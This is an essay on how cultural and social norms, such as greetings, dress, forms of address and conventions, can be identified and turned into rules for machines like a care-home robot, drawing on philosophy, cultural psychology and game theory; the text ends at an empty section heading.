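# Cultural and Social Norms as Sources of Rules for Machines

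## What norms are and why machines need them

Norms are the mostly unwritten rules by which members of a group judge one another's conduct, and people who build machines to work among humans must take them into account. When a care robot starts work in a residential home, nobody has written down where it should walk to avoid disturbing anyone, whom it should greet first in the morning, or who may change the television channel. The residents and staff know the answers, or act as if they do, but most would struggle to list them for an engineer.

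*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) opens with a similar case. A new member of staff in the common room has to learn where to walk, when and how she may change the channel, and how residents line up when the snacks arrive. She watches the others and notices corrections, disapproval and reprimands. People expect her to learn the rules reasonably quickly and then to hold others to them. A care robot in the same room has to learn the same things.

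The robot is physically able to roll through the middle of a card game or switch off the news halfway through, but that doesn't settle whether it should. Li and colleagues build their simulated communities around this gap between what is possible and what is permitted. A newcomer can always carry out a forbidden move, and only the public reaction afterwards shows that it was forbidden. A robot with only a floor plan and a good motor controller therefore lacks much of what it needs.

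### The words for different kinds of rule

Setman and Kelly (2020), in a survey of the psychology of norms, use "norm" for any social rule about what is "appropriate, allowed, required, or forbidden", from the rule against theft to the rule about how close to stand to someone while talking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), social scientists have often blurred the differences between moral, social and legal norms, and between norms and conventions. The table distinguishes the main terms.

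| Term | Meaning | Example from the home |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Something a person does regularly, whatever others do | A resident brushes her teeth before breakfast |
| Descriptive norm | A pattern that people follow because they see or expect others to follow it, with no thought that they owe it to anyone | Visitors hang their coats by the back door because the other coats are there |
| Convention | One of several workable ways of acting together, which each person keeps to because they expect the others to | People keep to the left in the corridor |
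| Moral rule | A rule that people hold to whatever others do | Do not hurt a resident |
| Law | An explicit rule that the state lays down and backs with formal penalties | Theft from a resident is a crime |
| Value | A general idea of what is worth caring about, which names no particular act | Respect for old age |
| Sanction | Any response that marks an act as approved or disapproved, from a frown to exclusion | The conversation stops when the robot parks in front of the television |

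Most of these differences lie in people's reasons, which makes them hard to see from outside. The encyclopedia gives tooth brushing as an example of a habit. An observer who recorded only behaviour could not tell it apart from a shared rule of fairness, since nearly everyone does both, but nobody brushes their teeth on condition that the neighbours do. Dress raises the same difficulty. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) counts dress codes as conventions, along with putting the fork to the left of the plate, but makes an exception for the very religious person who wears a skullcap as a sign of a compact with God. That person would wear it even if no one else did, and so is not following a convention, but a camera in the lounge would record the same skullcap either way.

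Conventions differ from social norms in who is harmed when somebody deviates. Strangers may greet each other by bowing, shaking hands or putting their palms together. On Bicchieri's analysis, a newcomer who picks the wrong greeting mostly harms himself, by looking uncouth. The others lose nothing they would notice, so they have no reason to punish him. Breaking a social norm harms others, and they react. Browning and LeCun make the same distinction in *AI Chatbots Don't Care About Your Social Norms* (March 2023), noting that people sanction those who violate a norm, sometimes openly and sometimes just by avoiding them.

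A convention can come to carry penalties, though. Bicchieri imagines two people who settle on a signalling code that one of them never liked. If the other person then makes a mistake, the message fails and the one who gave way has made the sacrifice for nothing, so a penalty even for innocent mistakes begins to look reasonable. Something similar could happen with greetings in the care home once residents start to take the wrong one as a slight.

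Bicchieri distinguishes moral rules from social norms by asking whether people would accept the excuse "others did it too". People will accept it from a man who did not pay his dues because he knows that nobody pays, but few would accept it from a soldier who killed prisoners because his fellow soldiers did. She grants that it is debatable how sharp the distinction is.

A law differs from a social norm mainly in its form. The state establishes a law explicitly and spells out whom it binds, under what conditions, and what happens to those who disobey. A social norm usually has no identifiable author or starting date, and people enforce it informally. They ridicule or ostracize those who violate it, but they also reward those who comply with praise, status and a good reputation, whereas obeying the law earns no formal reward.

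Values guide conduct less directly than any of these. Two care homes can share a respect for old age yet have opposite rules, with staff using first names in one to show warmth and insisting on surnames in the other. An engineer who gives a robot only the value still has to decide how it should address people.

The rules at issue in the lounge are cultural and social norms. A cultural norm is a standard of conduct based on what an act means to the members of a group, who may, for example, see covering the head as a sign of respect. A social norm is a rule that people prefer to follow provided that enough others follow it and think it ought to be followed. Many authors use the two terms interchangeably, and one rule can be both.

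### From norms to machine rules

A machine rule is any standard that people build into a machine, train it on or instruct it to follow. It can be code, such as a command in the robot's motion controller to stop when a person stands within half a metre, or a plain-language instruction, such as "address residents by surname unless they ask otherwise". A machine can also learn a rule that nobody wrote. If the robot learned to find its way from recordings in which staff always pass behind the armchairs, it will tend to do the same, and its engineers may never have noticed the rule.

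A robot that talks will probably do so through a language model, a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing, from which it learns the usual ways to order a meal or apologise for lateness, as well as the abuse and crackpot claims that people post online. Browning and LeCun write that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could say the wrong thing in only one way, by giving a statistically unlikely reply. For ChatGPT, human evaluators also rated the model's replies, and further training reinforced the ones they marked as good. Developers now often have another AI system do the rating, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes as a top-down way of training for virtues such as honesty and helpfulness. A company, or the care home itself, can also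 put written instructions ahead of the conversation to tell the model how to behave, and the model's replies then depend on those instructions as well as on its training.

Browning and LeCun thought this does not get a machine very far with norms. Chatbots end up "loosely conforming to our norms, but they are not bound by them", because a chatbot has no reputation to lose and feels no shame. Some of their evidence, the erratic behaviour of chatbots in early 2023, is now dated, but the difference between matching a pattern and being answerable for one's conduct does not depend on it.

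Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) raise a more technical objection in *Reading the Room*. The usual training methods fit a model to the judgments of individuals, or to some aggregate of them, while a norm belongs to a group and consists of what its members enforce on each other. A thousand evaluators may each approve of a reply that uses first names, but their approval is no evidence of what the residents of a particular home expect from a newcomer.

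Written instructions avoid this problem when somebody already knows the norm and can state it. On floor plans it had already seen in Li and colleagues' simulated communities, GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, finished its task without breaking the local norm in 44.0% of test episodes when it had to work out the norm for itself, and in 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm. At least in that setting, most of the difficulty lies in finding out what the norm is. Researchers call this missing skill normative competence, the ability to work out from behaviour and sanctions what a community permits, and to act on it. The two 2026 papers share two authors, Seokhyun Baek and Gillian Hadfield, so their findings are not fully independent.

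### What laws and moral principles leave open

The law and a few sound moral principles forbid a robot to injure people or take their belongings, but they don't settle most of what it should do in an ordinary day. Lawyers have long known the same problem in contracts, which cannot list every situation in advance. *Law Informs Code* (2022) describes the gaps in contracts as combinations of a situation and an act to which the contract assigns no value, and observes that open standards such as "reasonable" and "material" often fill them. A robot given such a standard would still have to work out what it means in each case. What counts as a reasonable distance from somebody's armchair, for example, depends a good deal on what the people in the room are used to.

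*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies this idea to machines using the example of a person hired to carry boxes. Suppose the job is in the care home. The porter walks round a half-finished jigsaw on the lounge floor, although his contract mentions only boxes. Courts and customs supply the terms the contract left out, so a careless worker may have to pay damages or may find that people stop dealing with him. A robot rewarded only for delivering boxes has no such terms to draw on. The paper concludes that alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people actually want, can't be solved without support from these outside norms and institutions. Bicchieri similarly observes that contracts formally regulate the relation between employer and employee, but reputation and the threat of gossip or blacklisting usually have more influence on what people do.

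One obstacle to writing down the missing terms is their number. Wynn and colleagues point out that a human community treats almost every act as either acceptable or unacceptable. Norms include permissions as well as prohibitions, so "one is free to choose what books to read" is a norm, as is "it is wrong to read blasphemous books." Browning and LeCun mention the rule about how long to wait before honking at a traffic light, which nobody would think to put in a manual until a machine got it wrong.

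Norms can also differ from one home to the next, and they change over time. New norms can emerge within a single episode of repeated interaction, so a list of norms that is correct now may be out of date in a few months.

Most norms have never been put into words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a system of norms to a grammar, which marks what is acceptable and which nobody designed. The comparison is useful for engineers because people who speak a language fluently often cannot state its rules. Sanctions seldom help, since the usual signals listed by Wynn and colleagues include silence, avoidance and withdrawal of cooperation, none of which shows which norm was broken. If people in the lounge stop talking when the robot comes in, the cause could be its speed, its voice, the spot where it stopped, or something unrelated to the robot.

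Many norms are also arbitrary, so reasoning from principles will not produce them. Respect for the residents, for example, does not imply that the snack queue starts at the window. Researchers call an enforced rule a silly rule if its content has no direct effect on anyone's welfare, and many dress rules are examples. According to Li and colleagues, people punish violations of silly rules just as seriously as violations of rules that prevent real harm, so a robot cannot safely ignore them. Wynn and colleagues make the stronger claim that silly rules are essential to the stability of the normative system, which they take from earlier work and do not test. Even if that claim is wrong, a care home robot is doing its job badly if it offends residents by cutting in at the wrong end of the queue, however arbitrary the queue's starting point is.

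A norm can be bad even if a community enforces it. The encyclopedia cites norms that discriminate against women and minorities, and notes that such norms can last even when they are harmful or inefficient. Bicchieri warns of an ingrained tendency to infer what people ought to do from what they do. In her view, the rights and duties that people feel under a social norm have no deeper foundation than long habits of acting and expecting others to act in certain ways. Builders who copy a community's norms into a machine will copy the bad ones too, unless they check for them.

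### The order of the work

Builders turn norms into machine rules through several steps, roughly in order. They first identify the norms, which for the television means watching the lounge for some time and asking who touches the remote control and what happens when the wrong person does. They measure how many residents and staff share each expectation, and how strongly, since one loud resident's view can be mistaken for everyone's. They consult the texts and people with authority there, especially where a rule has a religious meaning that an outsider would miss. They then write the rule and its exceptions in a form the machine can apply. They test the machine, and if it does badly they may return to the lounge with new questions. They must also decide which norms the machine should not follow, such as an expectation that residents of one ethnic group wait until everyone else has eaten.

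## How cultural norms differ from social norms

Social norms depend on what people expect of each other, while cultural norms depend on what people take an act to mean. Someone could watch the older men in a care home take off their hats before dinner every evening for a month and still not know whether each man does it because the others expect him to, or what they would think of a man who kept his hat on. This is only a working distinction, because authors disagree on the terms and some reject the distinction altogether.

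### Bicchieri's conditions for a social norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri set out her account of social norms in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). On her account, the rule that one asks before changing the television channel is a social norm among the residents if enough of them know that it exists and applies when somebody is watching, and if each of them prefers to follow it provided that she has two beliefs about the others. The first is an empirical expectation, a belief about what others in the group will do, in this case that enough of them ask before changing the channel. The second is a normative expectation, a belief about what others in the group think one ought to do, in this case that she ought to ask as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another version of the second condition, in which she also believes that the others want her to ask and may punish her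 if she doesn't. Some people comply because they may be punished, and others because they think the expectation is legitimate.

How many followers a norm needs before someone will follow it too varies from person to person. One resident may stop asking before she changes the channel once she has seen two people grab the remote control, while another keeps asking until hardly anyone else does. Neither can count the followers exactly, so each relies on her own estimate. A norm can survive many violations, especially if it is new or people don't think it matters much.

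Because the preference is conditional, people can abandon a norm without any change in their preferences. The encyclopedia gives the example of a large group of thieves moving into an honest community. People there eventually stop expecting honesty from each other and lose their own reason to be honest. A norm can also influence people who are never seen to follow it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving Ik hunter-gatherers hunted alone so that they would not have to share their prey, and went out of their way to avoid receiving gifts. They hid because of a norm of reciprocity, but someone who only counted acts of sharing might have concluded that they had no such norm.

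Bicchieri later added the idea of a reference network, the people whose conduct and opinions matter to someone's choice. In *Social Norms and Social Practices*, Lawless repeats Bicchieri's example of a new mother in Sierra Leone who has learned that colostrum, the first milk, is good for a newborn. She may still not feed it to her baby if her mother-in-law and the older women of the village disapprove. In the care home, the reference network for the television may be the six residents who sit in front of it every afternoon, and the manager may not be part of that network.

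None of these conditions requires anybody to approve of the rule. Every resident could privately think asking is a waste of time and still ask because she believes the others care. Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, in *Explaining Norms* (2013), don't accept this as a norm. Their definition requires a significant proportion of the group to actually hold attitudes that support the principle, and a significant proportion to know that they do. The difference matters to anyone building a robot because a norm of the kind Bicchieri allows could disappear quickly if the residents found out what the others really thought, whereas a norm that meets Brennan and his co-authors' definition would probably persist.

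### Winks, twitches and accountability

A well-known example of shared meaning comes from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who borrowed it from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle for his essay *Thick Description* (1973). Two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids. One has a twitch and the other is winking at a friend. A camera would record the same movement twice, but only the second boy has done something that others can understand, because he did it on purpose, to a particular person, using a code they both already knew. A third boy makes the same movement to mock the wink, which he thinks was clumsy. Geertz thought that an anthropologist's job was to describe which of these things was happening, and that a record of the eyelid movements would not help with this.

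The social meaning of an act is what people take it to indicate about the actor or the relationship, such as respect, distance or insult. A cultural norm exists when the members of a group hold that one ought to do or avoid an act because of what it means to them. Meaning alone doesn't make a norm, since a wink has a social meaning but nobody is obliged to wink.

Brennan and his co-authors explain how a norm can produce meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think the function of norms is to make people accountable to each other, so that they can praise those who comply and blame those who don't. Once people can expect compliance from each other, complying comes to represent shared values and sometimes a common identity. A mere habit doesn't gain this meaning, because nobody is accountable for following it. If visitors hang their coats by the back door only because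 other coats are there, nobody learns anything about a visitor who leaves a coat on a chair.

The encyclopedia has a good example from the English Civil War, although it uses the example for a different purpose. The Puritans cut their hair short and the royalists wore it long, and Charles Mackay wrote in 1841 that each side judged the other's morals and intelligence by it. Hair length had no direct connection with religion or the monarchy, but it acquired one because each party held its members to a style. People could then tell which side a stranger was on from his haircut. The wink shows that meaning can also arise without any accountability, from a code that people use simply because it is convenient.

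### Acting on what others are believed to value

Psychologists used to explain differences between cultures mainly by the values people absorbed growing up. In *Intersubjective Culture*, Chiu, Gelfand and colleagues (2010) propose that people often act instead on the values and beliefs they think are widespread around them, which can differ both from their own and from those most people actually hold. Acting on these perceptions also helps sustain them, because each person's behaviour gives others evidence of what people value and believe.

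Much of the support comes from surveys that asked people about their own values and those of their compatriots. Poles and Americans endorsed individualist and collectivist values to the same extent, but Poles expected their compatriots to lean towards collectivism, and Americans expected theirs to lean towards individualism. In a Japanese survey, most people said they wanted to be more independent than interdependent, but expected the reverse of other Japanese. These beliefs about others often explained behaviour better than personal values did. For instance, perceived collectivism, but not personal collectivism, accounted for cultural differences in how far people are persuaded by appeals to what everyone else does. Personal values better explained some other behaviour, including helping people and self-directed behaviour.

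In the extreme case, most members privately reject a norm but believe that most others accept it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. At Princeton University in the early 1990s, students were on average less comfortable with heavy drinking than they thought others were. The men acted on the norm they perceived, and their private attitudes gradually moved towards it.

Heejung Kim and Hazel Markus (1999) asked travellers at an airport to fill in a short questionnaire and offered each of them a choice of five pens as a thank-you. The pens differed only in colour, and one or two were of the less common colour. When only one pen was of the less common colour, 77% of European Americans and 31% of East Asians took it, according to Hasegawa, in *「文化」をめぐる行動随伴性 (1)*. Kim and Markus concluded that Americans had learned to like uniqueness and East Asians to like conformity.

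Yamagishi, Hashimoto and Schug (2008), in *Preferences Versus Strategies as Explanations for Culture-Specific Behavior*, suspected that the East Asian travellers were avoiding trouble, because taking the only green pen leaves none for the next person, who may have wanted it. The researchers asked 55 students in Japan and 50 in the United States which pen they would take in four imagined situations. When the situation was much like the airport study, 70% of the Americans and 53% of the Japanese chose the odd pen. When asked to imagine choosing first among five people, the Americans became about as cautious as the Japanese. When the students imagined choosing last, so that nobody else could lose out, 72.0% of the Americans and 70.9% of the Japanese took the odd pen. The two groups also chose alike when they imagined buying a pen in a shop.

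So the two groups seem to have wanted much the same pen. They differed in the unclear case, where the Japanese students assumed that other people's reactions mattered and the Americans assumed that they didn't. These students only imagined the choice, but a second study offered real pens to 654 Japanese students. They were more likely to take the common colour when an experimenter held the cup than when they chose alone in a booth. They were also more likely to take it after playing a game in which other players could monitor them. The study varied the setting only for Japanese participants, so it can't show how Americans respond to an audience.

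Zou and Leung (2015), in *Enriching Cultural Psychology With Research Insights on Norms and Intersubjective Representations*, point out that these studies did not directly ask participants what disapproval they expected. Later experiments gave mixed results. Hashimoto, Li and Yamagishi (2011), in *Beliefs and preferences in cultural agents and cultural game players*, found that Japanese participants conformed to the majority only when standing out would clearly have negative social consequences, which supports the reputation account. Uchida, Savani and colleagues, in *Do you always choose what you like?*, found that Japanese participants were less likely than Americans to choose the thing they liked most, which also supports it. But subtle social cues brought the Japanese participants' choices closer to their preferences, which fits the account less well, because a reminder of other people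 should have made them more careful. The reputation account is probably right about the pens, but it may not explain every choice people make in front of others.

Garriy Shteynberg, who had co-written *Intersubjective Culture*, later raised a more general doubt in *A Conclusion, Yet an Opening to Enriching the Normative Approach of Culture* (2015), a joint reply to critics with Chiu, Gelfand and others. He suggested that beliefs about what others do may follow behaviour rather than cause it. Children learn to brush their teeth because their parents supervise them every evening, and they only later conclude that everyone else must do the same. If much of culture works like this, a newcomer who has memorized the local norms still lacks the routines, and a robot trained on recordings of what staff do might fit in better than one with an accurate list of what everybody believes.

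Chiu and colleagues also take a definition of cultural competence from the anthropologist Roger Keesing. By this definition, a competent member of a culture has a good theory of what the others know, believe and mean, and of the code they are following, but need not share their values. A robot with no values of its own could therefore be competent in the lounge, even if Browning and LeCun are right that it would feel no shame when it made a mistake.

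### Four questions to ask about a rule

These accounts suggest a test of four questions, asked in order, about anything people regularly do. The first three are about expectations and the last is about meaning.

| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Would people still do it alone? | It may be a habit, a personal conviction, or a norm that has become automatic | They do it for, or with, other people |
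| Would they still do it if the others stopped? | It is a habit, a moral rule or a religious duty | It is a descriptive norm, a convention or a social norm |
| Would they still do it if nobody disapproved of leaving it out? | It is a descriptive norm or a convention | It is a social norm |
| Would others read something into it if a person did it or left it out? | It is a cultural norm, provided that people also think one ought to do it | Whatever holds it in place, it is not a shared meaning |

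According to the encyclopedia, people often keep to a norm even when nobody could find out, so private compliance doesn't by itself settle what kind of norm it is. Bicchieri's explanation is that people learn a norm in typical situations and then apply it by default until it becomes too burdensome, without working out each time whether anyone is watching. A resident who says "excuse me" to an empty corridor is probably doing this. It helps to ask what people would do if they were alone for good. Bicchieri imagines the last person left alive on earth, and writes that a broken chair would still be a chair in that world, but there would be no norms, because they exist only as long as people believe in them.

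The question about disapproval is also ambiguous. Lawless complains that Bicchieri sometimes treats the young mother as deferring to her mother-in-law's judgment and sometimes as avoiding her anger, as if these were the same thing. If the mother-in-law still disapproved but stopped scolding, a mother who feared the scolding would change what she does, but one who deferred to her judgment would not. It therefore helps to ask what people would do if nobody voiced disapproval separately from what they would do if nobody disapproved.

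### Greeting: the bow, the handshake and the kiss

The choice of bow, handshake or kiss as a greeting is mostly a convention. People use the common form because it avoids confusion, and they would do so even if nobody disapproved of the others. Someone who moves from a place where people shake hands to one where they bow will usually start bowing, and would stop if everyone else did. In France, the usual number of kisses on the cheek varies by region, and two people who expect different numbers can collide awkwardly, though neither would call it an offence.

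A member of staff who walks past a resident every morning without a word is likely to be criticized for it, which makes greeting itself a social norm. Greeting also has a meaning, so ignoring an offered hand is an insult wherever people normally shake hands. Even the choice among forms has some meaning. Bicchieri counts using a handkerchief as a convention, but she observes that a man who blows his nose into his hands where others use a handkerchief sends the wrong signal about who he is.

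In the spring of 2020, people in many countries stopped greeting each other with handshakes and kisses because of the coronavirus. Few took offence, since everybody knew the reason. Within weeks, a refused handshake no longer signalled hostility. A machine that had learned from earlier recordings that it did would have routinely misclassified people as hostile.

### Dress: bandannas, head coverings and mourning colours

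Bicchieri's last person on earth used to belong to a motorcycle club whose members wore a red bandanna as a sign of distinction and belonging, and took offence if someone didn't. She might still wear hers out of nostalgia, but nobody is left to see the signal or to reproach her for going without it. The answer to the first three questions is no, because she has no reason to wear it alone, and she wore it because the others did and minded if she didn't. The answer to the last question is yes, since wearing it showed people who she was. Wearing the bandanna was therefore both a social norm and a cultural norm, and it stopped being either when the club disappeared.

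Head coverings are harder because people can wear the same garment for different reasons. For the devout man with the skullcap, the answer to the first three questions is yes. Another man in the same congregation may wear one only because it would look odd not to, and take it off on the way home. Bicchieri also mentions foreign women who have to cover their heads in a Muslim country, as an example of people who don't care much about what a norm stands for and comply because of the sanctions. Their headscarves may look identical to a believer's, but if the penalties disappeared, the visitors would probably take theirs off and the believer would not.

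The meaning of a mourning colour depends on a shared expectation about who wears it and when. Mourners wear black in much of Europe, and white is traditional in much of India and China. Either colour would do, as is typical of a convention, but once a community has settled on one, a widow in the wrong colour may seem not to be grieving. If people gradually stopped wearing black for the dead, a widow who wanted her neighbours to know of her loss would have to find another way to tell them. Some widows would go on wearing black at home with the curtains drawn, so even here not everyone would answer the first question the same way.

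### Politeness and forms of address

French speakers have to choose between *tu* and *vous* each time they address somebody, and the choice indicates how close they are or who ranks higher. In the care home, the equivalent choice is between first names and surnames. *Politeness: Some Universals in Language Usage* (1987), by Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, presents the most influential theory of such choices, drawing mainly on English, Tamil and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico. The theory starts from "face", the public self-image that everybody wants to protect. Face includes a wish for approval (positive face) and a wish not to be imposed on (negative face). Many ordinary acts threaten one or the other. A request to move a walking frame, for example, threatens the listener's negative face.

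Brown and Levinson propose that speakers estimate how serious the threat is by adding up three things:

W = D + P + R

W is the weight of the threat, D the social distance between speaker and listener, P the listener's power over the speaker, and R how big an imposition the act is in that culture. If W is low, the speaker can just say "move your frame". As W rises, she will first add some friendliness, then add hedges and apologies, then only hint that the corridor is rather narrow. If W is high enough, she won't mention the frame at all. Cultures differ in how they assess D, P and R, but Brown and Levinson hold that the wish for face and the reasoning from it are universal.

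Linguists who work on Japanese and Chinese have disputed this. Yoshiko Matsumoto pointed out in 1988 that Japanese speakers have to choose among verb forms of different politeness even to remark that today is Saturday, a sentence that imposes on nobody. The form marks the speaker's position relative to the listener. Sachiko Ide (1989) called this *wakimae*, usually translated as discernment, meaning that speakers recognize what their place requires rather than calculate how to get something done. Matsumoto also mentions a phrase Japanese people use when introduced that literally asks the other person to treat them well. In Brown and Levinson's terms it should be an imposition, but Japanese listeners hear it as courteous because the speaker is expressing dependence on them. Yueguo Gu (1990) argued that in Chinese a pressing invitation to dinner doesn't normally threaten the guest's freedom,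 although under Brown and Levinson's theory it should.

These objections weaken the assumption that a speaker begins with a neutral sentence and adds politeness as needed. They don't show that politeness has nothing in common across languages, and distance and rank clearly matter in Japanese as well. But a care robot that speaks Japanese has no neutral sentence to begin with. Any verb form it uses will place it above, below or level with the resident, and its builders have to decide which before it can make even a simple remark.

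Forms of address also depend on what others do. Around 1970 Swedes largely dropped titles and began to address almost everyone as *du*, the familiar form. Once most people had changed, the old forms no longer came across as merely correct, even from Swedes who had never stopped using them, and some listeners now find the formal *ni* cold. People in the same building may well differ on the question about disapproval. Some of the staff would drop surnames tomorrow if the older residents stopped minding. Others would keep them because they use the surname to show respect for somebody who is eighty-five, and they would feel rude without it even if nobody else minded.

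### When expectation and meaning come apart

Suppose a new resident comes to dinner wearing a skullcap. The other men take their hats off at the table to show respect, and they frown at anyone who forgets. The new resident keeps his head covered to show respect to God. The others expect every man at the table to bare his head, but for him doing so would show disrespect.

A robot that had learned only what the group expects would misjudge the man in the cap. After watching hundreds of dinners, it knows that men uncover their heads and that others react badly when one doesn't. If its job includes helping new residents settle in, it may quietly advise him to take off his cap, which would insult him even though the robot's information about the group is accurate. Another robot, which had learned only from books what covering the head can mean, would not know what the people in the room still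 expect. Having read that people cover their heads to show respect, it might advise the bareheaded men to put something on. Or it might have read in an old etiquette manual that a hat at the table is an insult, and reproach a resident in a home where nobody has cared about hats for twenty years.

The robots fail in different circumstances. Expectations learned from behaviour work well when the situation resembles those on record, but tend to fail when somebody new arrives or the reason for the behaviour changes. People who know what a rule means can extend it to new cases. If someone explained the skullcap to the other men, most would probably stop frowning, because they would see that the newcomer was being respectful in his own way. A robot given the reason the men take their hats off could guess this. But it could learn only from the men's actual expectations whether the rule was still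 in force, and how strongly they would object if it guessed wrong.

Geertz's third boy illustrates a further difficulty. Two residents might greet each other with an elaborate military salute as a joke about their time in the same regiment. A robot that copied the salute would be following the local pattern exactly, but the two men might think it was mocking them.

### The view that there is only one kind

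Many researchers don't separate cultural from social norms. Setman and Kelly, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, use "norm" broadly enough to cover both, and say that social sanctions and pressure typically maintain the resulting behaviour. In this sense, the hats, the television and the mourning dress all involve the same kind of norm. Morris, Hong and colleagues (2015), in *Normology*, combine concepts from several disciplines in one model. In it, norms exist both externally, as regular behaviour, patterns of sanctioning and established practices, and internally, as personal standards and beliefs about what others do and approve of. They use the model to explain how cultures persist and change, with no separate category for rules that rest on meaning. Zou and Leung use "social norms" and "cultural norms" side by side. They do distinguish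 norms, which they describe as typical responses to specific situations, from shared beliefs about a group's core values.

One argument for treating cultural and social norms as a single category is that they depend on each other. The bandanna meant something only because the club expected its members to wear it, and a mourning colour loses its meaning if enough people ignore it. Expectations also depend on shared meanings. In the joint reply of 2015, Ching Wan takes up Wagner, Kello and Howarth's point that people need shared representations to interpret the actions of someone following a norm. The men at dinner can't expect respect from each other unless they already agree on what counts as respect.

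Lawless develops this into a theory, using the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's argument against the idea that law consists of a sovereign's commands. Hart argued that a parliament can issue commands only because earlier rules determine who belongs to it and what counts as its decision, so some law must come before the commands. Lawless applies the same reasoning to the mother-in-law in Sierra Leone. Young mothers defer to her because their community already represents mothers-in-law as authorities on babies, and that representation can't itself consist of deference to mothers-in-law. He therefore defines social norms as the norms within a practice that represents people, relationships and acts in a certain way, where others cooperate with that representation and refuse to cooperate with competing ones. The practice thus includes both the meaning, which is the representation, and the sanction,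 which is the refusal to cooperate.

The argument is convincing where the people whose opinions count have some special standing. It is weaker for the television, where the other viewers matter only because they are watching and will complain. Bicchieri could reply that no earlier norm is needed to explain why somebody wants to avoid a complaint. The devout man's skullcap poses the opposite problem. His whole congregation understands its meaning, but he would keep wearing it if all of them stopped. Anyone who wants a single category has to either count his rule as a norm and give up the idea that people follow norms on condition that others do, or exclude it and give it another name.

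## Why norms let people predict one another

People who share a rule can guess what a stranger is about to do, whether the rule rests on expectation, on meaning or on both. A resident of the care home who meets a new neighbour in the corridor has about a second to choose between a bow and a handshake. Each person's best choice depends on what the other will do, and thinking harder doesn't help because they would only be guessing at each other's guesses. Most explanations of how people solve this problem come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

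### Focal points and precedent

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described puzzles in which people had to coordinate their choices without talking. In one, two people won a prize only if they both named the same side of a coin. Neither side is better, but 36 of the 42 people he asked said heads. In another, they had to meet somebody in New York without having agreed on a place or time. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. These answers are focal points, options that people pick without talking because each expects the others to find them obvious. Most of Schelling's respondents lived in Connecticut, and their trains to New York arrived at Grand Central. People from elsewhere might have found another place obvious, so a machine could not work out the answer from a street map.

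The philosopher David Lewis used this idea in *Convention* (1969) to explain how people keep solving the same problem in the same way. In his hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people rang back, both got a busy signal, and if both waited, the call did not resume. Residents settled on having the original caller ring back. Once people knew this had worked before, it was the obvious choice for the next call. Precedent therefore works as a focal point, and each successful call adds to the precedent.

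Lewis's definition applies to something that the members of a population regularly do in a situation that keeps coming up. It is a convention if, in almost every instance:

1. almost everyone conforms to it;
2. almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform;
3. almost everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. almost everyone prefers that any one more person conform, provided that almost everyone else does;
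5. almost everyone would prefer conformity to some alternative if almost everyone followed that instead, and people could not follow both at once.

The third condition rules out serious conflicts of interest. The fourth means that a resident who bows also wants the newcomer to bow, since a mismatch spoils the greeting for both. The fifth makes the convention arbitrary, because handshakes would have worked as well.

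Lewis also required all of this to be common knowledge. If the manager sends each resident a private letter saying that people in the home now bow, everyone knows the rule, but nobody knows whether the others got a letter. If she announces it at dinner, everyone hears it and sees the others hear it. Each resident then has reason to expect bows, to think that the others expect them, to think that the others think so too, and so on without end. Lewis required only that people have grounds for each step. He did not claim that anybody goes through the whole series.

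Some philosophers think that David Lewis required too much of people and relied too heavily on precedent. Margaret Gilbert objected that a past success does not by itself give perfectly rational people a reason to repeat it, since each would repeat it only if she expected the other to. They also need to be inclined to follow precedent. Ruth Millikan went further in *Language Conventions Made Simple* (1998). She defined conventions as patterns that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent, and she did not require common knowledge. The main rival to the game-theoretic account uses her definition.

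### A bow, a handshake and a robot

The value of knowing a convention is easy to calculate in a small example. Two people greet each other at the same moment. They earn 1 point each if both bow, 2 each if both shake hands, and nothing if one bows while the other holds out a hand.

| | He bows | He offers a hand |
|---|---|---|
| She bows | 1 each | 0 each |
| She offers a hand | 0 each | 2 each |

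Let p be the chance that he bows. Bowing earns her p points on average, and offering a hand earns her 2(1 − p). Bowing is the better choice when

p > 2(1 − p), which means p > 2/3.

A visitor who knows nothing about the place might put p at one half. She should then offer a hand, because she would expect a full point from that and only half a point from bowing. If she learns that the local convention is to bow and that nine people in ten follow it, this better forecast alone makes bowing her best choice, because bowing is now worth 0.9 points and a handshake only 0.2.

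Suppose that some encounters are with robots that always offer a hand, and that people choose their greeting before they can tell whether they are meeting a human or a robot. If every human bows and robots account for a share m of encounters, then p = 1 − m, and bowing is the better choice only while robots make up less than a third of encounters. Beyond that, a sensible person starts offering a hand, which lowers p and gives others more reason to switch. If one human in ten already shakes hands, robots need only about 26% of encounters to start the same process.

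On these numbers everyone ends up better off, with 2 points per greeting instead of 1. But the numbers leave out what the bow means to the people who use it. If a bow were worth 2 and a handshake 1, robots would have to account for more than two-thirds of encounters to undo the convention. If people can tell robots from neighbours before greeting them, they can shake hands with robots and keep bowing to neighbours, so the robots give them no reason to abandon the convention.

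Robots that wait and copy whichever greeting they receive can undo a convention of bowing, even though an engineer might think this design the safest. When all the humans bow, a person who bows to everyone earns 1 point per encounter. A person who offers everyone a hand earns 2 points from each robot and nothing from each human, or 2m on average, where m is the share of encounters that are with robots. Copying robots therefore undo the bow once they make up more than half of encounters, because they reward people for breaking the convention as readily as for keeping it. Robots that always bow never undo it, since a person who offers them a hand earns nothing.

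### When interests conflict

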